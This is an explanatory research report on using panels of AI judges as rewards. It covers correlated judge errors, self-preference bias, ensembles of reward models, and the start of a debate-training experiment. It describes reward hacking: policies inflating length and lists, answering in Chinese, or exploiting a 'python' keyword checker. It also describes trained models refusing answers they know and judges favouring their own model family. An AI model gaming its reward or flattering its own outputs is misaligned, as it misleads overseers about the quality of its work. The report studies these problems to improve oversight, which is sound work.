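A developer who wants judges with different flaws might have models from several companies vote. The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

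The theorem also implies that if voters are right less than half the time, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were after one of the training runs, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. AI judges usually do better than chance, but it is doubtful whether they meet the theorem's other condition, independence.

Most evaluations relied on one large judge such as GPT-4 when *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families. A family is one developer's line of related models. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards particular models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

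### How much an average removes

Errors can overlap partly, and a short calculation gives the cost. Let each of J judges score a response with an error of variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The panel's error is the average of the J errors. Its variance is the sum of the J individual variances and the J(J − 1) covariances between judges, each equal to ρσ², divided by J²:

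Var(average error) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As more judges join the panel, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards ρσ², the shared error that averaging cannot remove.

With n fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

n never exceeds 1/ρ, however large J becomes. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges give less information than two independent ones. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people's answers resemble one another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to judges whose scores serve as a reward.

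### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for a seemingly diverse panel: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one statement implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The MNLI and SNLI datasets use this format, while AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. 100 people had labeled each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

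On 1,000 MNLI questions, the correlation between two judges' mistakes averaged 0.391 over the 36 possible pairs. The effective number is therefore

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Judges with this correlation can provide the information of at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges, no matter how many are used. Five judges provide the information of 1.96, so the last four of the nine add only 0.22.

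The raw counts also show the overlap. All nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Judges will share some mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli simulated independent judges that made the same kinds of mistake as the real ones, at the same rates, on easy, medium and hard questions. The simulated panel scored 94.0% on MNLI, while the real panel scored 72.0%. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a question that is hard only for models would not have counted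 as hard.

The table adds RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which the better one is already known.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted accuracy with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

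Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the stronger judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Some pairs do make fairly different mistakes, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, with a correlation of only 0.161, but a developer has to measure the errors to find them.

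Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

### Counting the votes differently

On three of the four datasets, the best judge alone beat the panel, and on MNLI the two were nearly tied. This is consistent with the findings of Verga and colleagues, who, according to Kohli, compared panels with the average judge, which is easier to beat because voting reduces the effect of individual quirks. But judges who share a mistake can outvote the best judge. Dropping any one of six judges from the MNLI panel raised its accuracy, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

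Kohli then tried three substitutes for a simple majority vote. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without an answer key. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy changed almost nothing. Giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1%, the largest improvement on that benchmark, but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

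On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would close nearly half of the gap. Weights proportional to accuracy cannot do this, because a judge that is right 84% of the time gets only slightly more weight than one that is right 75% of the time. Kohli concludes that the correlation is the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. That is too strong if it means that no weighting could make the panel much more accurate. However, finding the best judge requires an answer key, and the highest of nine scores usually slightly overstates that judge's accuracy.

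### Whether people overlap less

Kohli estimates that panels of people had an effective number of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for the models. The comparison is biased towards people, which weakens it as an argument for human reviewers.

Kohli's human panels had ten members rather than nine, but that is only a small part of the problem. Using the formula to find the correlation among the ten, then applying it to nine, gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. Kohli also simulated the panels by drawing ten labels for each question from the whole crowd's answers, which imitates picking ten people at random. Ten colleagues with the same training might share more mistakes.

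A more serious problem is that the answer key is the majority opinion of the same crowd. If most people misread a question, their mistake is scored as correct, and nine AI judges that read it properly are all marked wrong, which looks like a shared mistake. Both effects make people seem more independent than models.

At least some of the models' shared errors seem to be on questions where people also disagree. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 were among the third of questions on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the people. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But the answer key doesn't fully explain the overlap among models, because the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent judges on RewardBench, where the correct answers do not come from these people. Kohli gives no human figure for RewardBench,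 so the evidence that models share errors is much stronger than the evidence that people share fewer.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave questions from the same three datasets to 32 models and compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human answers. If people split 60/30/10 between three labels, a good panel should split in about the same way. A random sample of people also misses the true split, but by less as the sample grows. The researchers could therefore ask how many randomly chosen people would come as close as the panel did.

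The 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. When the researchers scored the judges' answers only as right or wrong, as Kohli did, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, no more than Kohli's nine. But the same panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people when the researchers measured how many different directions the judges' errors took.

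These numbers measure different things. A panel's errors can be diverse and its average still far from the target, because the average also depends on how large the errors are and whether they cancel. Li and colleagues constructed a panel of four in which error diversity rose by 14% while the squared error of the average rose by 25%. Saying that a panel is worth a certain number of people therefore means little without naming the measure. All of these measures also use human opinion as the target, which favors people when the aim is to find the truth rather than to predict what people think.

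The same study found that, for panels of five or seven, there was always a panel both more accurate and more diverse than the one made up of the most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members raised diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Strong judges with the same blind spots were partly redundant, so a weaker judge with different blind spots was more useful. The search needed human labels to score the candidate panels.

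### A panel that beat every member

A panel with a low effective number can still be more accurate than its best judge. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges at Amazon to check 12,726 product labels in four languages. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The 21 judges were seven models from different companies, each used with three prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The majority vote was still right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

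Differences between model families mattered more here than in Kohli's study. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and 0.34 between different models. With three votes, three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% on average, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

The reference labels favour the panel, however. A program generated a label for each product, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review when the panel's majority agreed, which happened for 88.9% of products. Experts decided the rest. If the program and the panel made the same mistake, the panel was marked right and any judge that disagreed was marked wrong. An expert audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, from which the researchers estimate that about 2.1% of all products have a wrong label of this kind. Correcting these labels would lower the panel's accuracy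 to about 93%. The best single judge would match that only if it had been right on roughly 70% of the mislabelled products, which is possible but seems unlikely, so the panel was probably still more accurate.

This panel beat its best member and Kohli's did not, despite their similar effective numbers, because the effective number describes the gain over a typical judge, and the best judge may be far better than typical. On MNLI, the average judge in Kohli's panel was right 67.5% of the time. The vote added 4.5 points, but the best judge was already 4.3 points above the average. At Amazon, the average judge was right 88.0% of the time, the best was about 4 points better, and the vote added about 7. Panels are most useful when no member is much better than the rest, or when nobody has the answer key needed to identify the one that is.

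### Judges that favour their own family

Sharing a family can also affect which answers a judge prefers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models compare answers from all four families to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

The researchers tested whether judges favor their own family's answers by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Comparing one judge's support for different families' answers would confuse bias with quality. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers, but those were also the best, so any fair judge would have done the same. Yi's answers were the weakest, so this comparison showed no bias in the Yi judge, even though it gave them 49.7% of the support and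 the other judges gave them only 42.1%. All four families' judges favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because it is familiar. They found such text easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. The researchers caution that this does not show that familiarity causes the preference, since text could be both more predictable and better. The preference was large enough to change results. When one judge in a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel that represented all four families equally.

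Newer models do not always favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to choose between their own answers and answers that two other AI judges had rated about equally good. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often each model picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. In 74% of comparisons, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer whichever order the two were shown in, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Since AI judges decided which answers were equally good, their biases could have distorted some of these figures.

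In evaluation, such biases can change which company's model wins. They affect training less directly, because the responses being compared usually all come from the same policy. If a judge adds the same bonus to all of them, the ranking stays the same. But if the judge favors familiar wording, some responses will get a larger bonus than others, and training can reinforce that wording.

### What a search finds in the remaining error

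All the accuracy figures so far come from answers that were not selected for fooling the panel. Training and best-of-n sampling test the judges harder, because both select for high scores and so can favour answers that fool the panel. Afrin and Shihab analyse best-of-n sampling, with K responses to each prompt and the panel's average score as the reward.

Each response's average score is its true quality, plus a bias b that is the same for every response to that prompt, plus an error that varies between responses. Let v be the variance of this last error after averaging over the judges. If large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the chance that a given response's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). The chance that any of K responses has such an error is at most K times that. This bound becomes small only when t is larger than about √(2v log K), so a search can expect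 to find errors up to roughly that size. The result is

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

The overstatement is the chosen response's score minus its true quality. The bias b inflates the score without affecting which response is chosen. The square-root term can affect the choice, and on average the chosen response is worse than the best available one by at most twice that term.

The table applies the square-root term to Kohli's correlation of 0.391, taking one judge's typical error (its standard deviation) as the unit. Kohli measured right and wrong answers rather than scores, so the numbers are only illustrative.

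| Panel | Best of 16 responses | Best of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.59 | 2.91 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.47 | 2.68 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.78 | 1.43 |

With 10,000 responses to choose from, adding an unlimited number of judges to the nine lowers the limit by only 8%, while making the nine independent would halve it. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so searching 625 times as many responses less than doubles it.

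These are upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The analysis also assumes that the responses come from a process whose errors remain centred on zero. Afrin and Shihab warn that training a policy can break this assumption. A policy can learn to write more responses that the panel overrates, whereas a program that samples responses finds them only by chance.

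They also tested five real judges on grade-school maths problems, using 32 answers from a small model for each problem. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overstated the quality of its choice by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably picked better answers than the plain average. The test covered only 120 problems, and the small model got about 3% of its answers right, so the panel often had no correct answer to find.

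### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among judges measures only the errors that differ between them, and averaging already reduces those. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the judges share.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone. If five judges all give a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an outside check, such as an answer key, a program that tests the answer, or a small set of human labels.

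Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time in Kohli's MNLI test, but Amazon's expert found no errors in 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed. The researchers could tell how reliable unanimity was in each task only because they had checked the answers against something other than the judges' votes.

Another AI judge is a doubtful outside check, because its scores may be noisy. Subtracting noisy scores from the panel's scores makes the checker's errors look like errors that all the panel's members share. Two checkers with unrelated errors can solve this, because comparing the two sets of differences removes the noise the checkers do not share. Afrin and Shihab recommend checkers that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge. They compared two outside AI judges from different families and found that the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and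 −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a response that one judge rated highly tended to get a lower rating from the other.

A firm guarantee also requires checking many pairs of answers. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the margin of uncertainty was about 35 times the typical error variance it was supposed to limit. The researchers estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Ensembles of reward models

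Experiments with reward models had already shown in 2023 how shared errors limit a group of reviewers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. Its five small reward models trained on the same labels and differed only in random settings, such as the order of the examples. The experiment compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. Taking the lowest score protects against a bad response as long as at least one model does not overrate it.

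The researchers reversed 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human inconsistency. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also prevented the decline with a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

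Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model, the general language model that later training adapts, would share too many errors. So they pretrained five models from scratch, with different random starting points and different samples of text, and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

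Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. The largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. The method of combining the scores made little difference, though the plain average was usually at or near the top and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

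The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about cautious scoring. One plausible reason is that randomly reversed labels give each small reward model somewhat different errors, which taking the lowest score can screen out. This doesn't work for errors that all the models learn from the same human preferences, because no model gives a lower score.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such habits. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers think training had pushed the policy towards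 responses far from the labelled examples, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

The larger reward model that measured the results was trained on the same human labels, and it missed some cases in which further training made the responses worse. PaLM 2, which was not trained on those labels, found more such cases.

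## A five-judge vote that passed on a shared mistake

A judge's errors on a fixed set of answers matter for training only if they change what the trained model does. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tracked such errors through 814 training runs. They found that a trained model can learn a judge's mistake about one kind of question and extend it to questions it never trained on, and that this also happened when five judges voted.

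### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The policy either answers a short factual question from memory or outputs "I don't know". An answer earns a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earns 0.5. If the grader makes no mistakes, a policy that is right with probability p earns p on average by answering, so answering earns more than "I don't know" only when p is above 0.5.

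Yue and Vance trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 750 questions per run and tested them on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key and five open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters from different developers. Each judge received only the question and the proposed answer, and output a probability that the answer was correct.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges were too lenient to teach caution. The Qwen judge accepted 80% of the untrained Llama model's answers to one set of questions, including about half of the wrong ones, and the resulting policy almost never said "I don't know". Telling the judge to say yes only when certain made little difference. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. For the Qwen judge and the Llama policy, the 35% target required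 a threshold of 0.98.

About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), and judges this strict differ only in which ones they reject.

### Twelve training answers

Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the Qwen judge at its 35% cut-off rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, which was just too low to pass.

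In a separate test, Yue and Vance used 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but for only 1% of the present-day states. Among the states whose capitals Qwen could name before training, the trained model refused to answer for 82% of the former states and 4% of the present-day ones.

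Part of this loss comes from general caution. The researchers also trained policies with the answer key but rejected some correct answers at random, so that the policies said "I don't know" about as often. Llama then refused to name about half of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen about a fifth.

To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, they copied the Mistral judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on those 12.

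| Former-state answers rejected in training | Qwen policy refuses | Llama policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 15% | 31% |
| 4 of 12 | 41% | 85% |
| 8 of 12 | 81% | 91% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% | 97% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a moderate cut-off, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Rejecting all 12 answers, which cover 1.6% of the training questions, instead of none raised refusals on questions about former-state capitals from 5% to 90%. They also trained policies on other lists of rejected answers, which included about as many correct answers as the strict judges rejected but none about capitals. Those policies refused about two-thirds of ordinary test questions but at most 2% of questions about former-state capitals.

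The policies could still name most of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies trained with the Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states for which they had refused to answer. Across four strict judges, the figure was 95% for Llama policies and 90% for Qwen policies.

The policies also differed more in how they treated former and present-day states than the judges did. At the 35% cut-off, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones.

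*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why a few consistent rejections can have so much influence. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. Unrelated errors mostly cancel in that total, while errors with a common pattern accumulate. On maths problems, reversing 30% of verdicts at random left the expected direction of training unchanged. Reversing about the same share by a rule based on response length turned it by more than 90 degrees, so training no longer pushed the model towards correct answers.

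### A more accurate panel with the same gap

Four of the judges, all from different companies, rejected many of the same correct answers. At the 35% cut-off, when one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Each of the four rejected roughly half of all correct answers, so even independent rejections would have overlapped often, about 45% of the time for Qwen's answers and 63% for Llama's.

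The panel of five accepted an answer if at least three judges did, with thresholds set so that it accepted 35% of answers. Given a right answer and a wrong one, it ranked the right one higher 96% of the time for Qwen's answers and 90% for Llama's, compared with 90–94% and 82–87% for single judges. But it rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. After training on the panel's verdicts, the policies refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they could give before training.

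The panel's accuracy could have allowed a looser cut-off. Yue and Vance loosened the cut-off until the panel accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at their 50% cut-offs. The panel then rejected only two of the 12 answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while single judges rejected between four and eight. The researchers did not train a policy with this looser panel. In the earlier test, four rejections had been enough for Llama to give up 85% of the category, although that grader was stricter about everything else.

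Another way to use a panel is to leave out answers on which its judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with two judges. Averaging the judges' scores gave 0.307 on a health benchmark, worse than the 0.338 from the better judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. This method would not have corrected the error in the capitals example, because there is no disagreement when every judge rejects "Rome".

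### Why accuracy and refusal rates hid the loss

The category was too small to affect the averages much. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former-state capitals that Llama could name, so refusing all of them would raise its refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points. In the test at the moderate cut-off, the policies that lost the category answered "I don't know" to 6% of ordinary questions, and those that kept it did so for 8%. The average reward fell from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100, but one can't tell from that drop where the problem lies.

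Strict judges also changed which questions the policies refused without increasing the total. Policies trained with strict judges withheld a known answer on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections that had the same overall refusal rate.

Yue and Vance recommend looking for such gaps before training. A developer can do this without an answer key by collecting the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting how often the judge rejects each kind. The strict judges rejected 75% of consistent answers about former states, compared with 46% of all of Llama's consistent answers and 39% of Qwen's.

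Questions of the form "In what country is X?" also stood out in the count. On new questions of this kind, Llama policies trained by strict judges declined to answer 83% of those the model had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

However, the check depends on choosing the right categories. Questions about capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of any kind of question, because most of the training examples were about familiar countries. At the moderate cut-off, the count also did not predict which kinds of question Llama would refuse.

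### Graders that kept the capitals

The table gives results on the question set that included the capitals. The scores are average rewards on new questions, out of 100, recalculated with correct verdicts.

| Grader | Qwen score | Llama score | Former-state capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0%, 0% |
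| Qwen judge shown the correct answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0%, 0% |
| Model's own majority answer | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9%, 11% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut-off | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |
| Vote of five judges, 35% cut-off | 65.5 | 67.6 | 85%, 95% |

The policies learned to be cautious when Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the open judges, judged them at its ordinary threshold. This is a good reason to pay for a stronger judge, but the researchers did not try one at a strict cut-off, so we don't know whether it would be safe there.

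Showing the Qwen judge the correct answer worked about as well as using the stronger model. But when the researchers tightened this judge to the 35% cut-off, the threshold forced it to reject correct answers even though it had been shown them. Qwen policies trained with it refused about a quarter of the questions about former-state capitals, and Llama policies refused almost three-quarters.

An answer key can make the same kind of mistake. On another question set, the key recognised only certain short phrasings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate check counted as right. In four of six Qwen runs, the policy ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. These policies had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Some graders are this harsh even when nobody has tightened them. *Checking the Checkers*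 cites a maths reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The better graders' knowledge of individual answers helped little on new questions. Training with those graders corrected about one more answer in a hundred than training on the model's own majority answers. The policy has no grader to consult on a new question, so it has to rely on its own confidence and on what it has learned about kinds of question. In this task, a reviewer's consistent mistakes about a kind of question therefore mattered more than its knowledge of particular facts.

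### The model's own vote

Because of this result, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no outside knowledge. Before training, they drew 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the policy received a reward of 1 for giving that answer. Otherwise, only "I don't know" was rewarded. Across six combinations of policy and question set, this method scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, with a margin of error of about a point.

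The exception was Qwen on a set of trivia questions, where the vote scored 3.4 points below the key. Qwen was overconfident there. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, they were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 to agree closed the gap, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right number. Requiring all 32 to agree was too strict on the set with the capitals, where it made the policies refuse 24% and 59% of the former-state questions.

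The votes also need to stay fixed. *TTRL* (2025) had already used a model's majority answer as a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the researchers took a new vote at each step, and the model at first improved about as fast as one trained with correct answers. Its accuracy on a set of hard maths problems started to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The model eventually gave nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. Votes collected from the model before training avoided this collapse.

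*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. One general model improved on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps.

In the maths experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the errors in majority votes cancelled out about as well as random errors would. But after training with correct answers, a majority of the model's answers were correct on 84.5% of test problems, compared with 77.2% after training with majority votes. The researchers expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions. If a model makes the same mistake throughout a subject, its vote will reward that mistake, and only a reviewer with different beliefs could correct it.

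Even so, when the votes came from one model, the trained model still answered about nine in ten of the questions about capitals that it learned to refuse under five judges from different companies. Having judges from different developers was less useful than having a grader without a consistent bias against one kind of question.

### Inherited mistakes and reward hacking

Overgeneralisation explains the loss of the capitals better than reward hacking does. A policy that hacks its reward gives bad answers that the reviewer accepts, whereas here the judge rejected good answers and the policy stopped giving them. The loss is a little like reward hacking in that refusing a question can earn more than a correct answer the judge would reject. But Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, and so earned 0.5 where the right answer would have earned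 1.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. When the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. A policy can switch languages to satisfy a bad checker, but it has no such way out when the checker rejects the only correct answer to a question, such as the capital of the Roman Empire. The researchers note that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject.

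Wrongly accepted answers can also affect answers to new questions, but only if they share a feature that the policy can detect. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, policies often memorised a wrong answer that the judge had rewarded, but only 9% of this effect carried over to new questions. By contrast, a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. A lone bracket is such a useful trick for the same reason, since a policy can output it for any question.

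Reward hacks and inherited mistakes call for different panels. Requiring a second judge's approval can block a hack, but when the inherited mistake is rejecting correct answers, it can only add more rejections. Training then needs a reviewer who accepts those answers and a rule for combining verdicts that lets that reviewer change the result.

### Model size, task and strictness

The main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered short questions from memory. The judges' mistakes carried over more weakly to smaller models, and Yue and Vance did not test larger ones. They also tried open-ended requests, both harmful and harmless, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by subject. That left no pattern for a policy to learn, so they trained no model on that task.

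How much a policy loses depends heavily on strictness. At the moderate cut-off, Llama refused 42% of the former-state capitals after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but only 3% with Gemma and 7% with OLMo. Single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%. The researchers also kept judges at the usual threshold and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. This avoided the extra loss of capitals, but the Qwen policy gave about twice as many wrong answers with the Qwen judge as with the answer key.

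## Adding an opposing model: Google DeepMind's debate experiment

The judges in a panel all do the same job, and none is rewarded for finding a flaw that the others missed. Debate training adds a different kind of variety by giving the participants opposed goals. One model proposes an answer, an opponent earns reward by persuading the judge that the answer is wrong, and the judge decides after reading both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not find a flaw alone might still recognise one that an opponent pointed out.

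Most experiments since then have used debate to help a judge assess already trained models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead used debate as the source of the training reward and measured whether the policy still learned to game its judge.

### Alice, Bob and the judge

The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. One role, Alice, solved each problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles with different instructions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems when it tried them itself. Alice started slightly below that and soon passed it.

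Both players reason in private before writing anything visible. The judge reads the problem, Alice's solution and Bob's critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob receives 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer. In a post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney", although a prosecutor might be a closer comparison. Bob may even lie, because its only purpose is to put pressure on Alice's solution.

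The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw Alice's solution but no critique. In another run, they based the reward on the answer key to estimate how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

### What happened to the judge

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and fell. To follow the judge's part in this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

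MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

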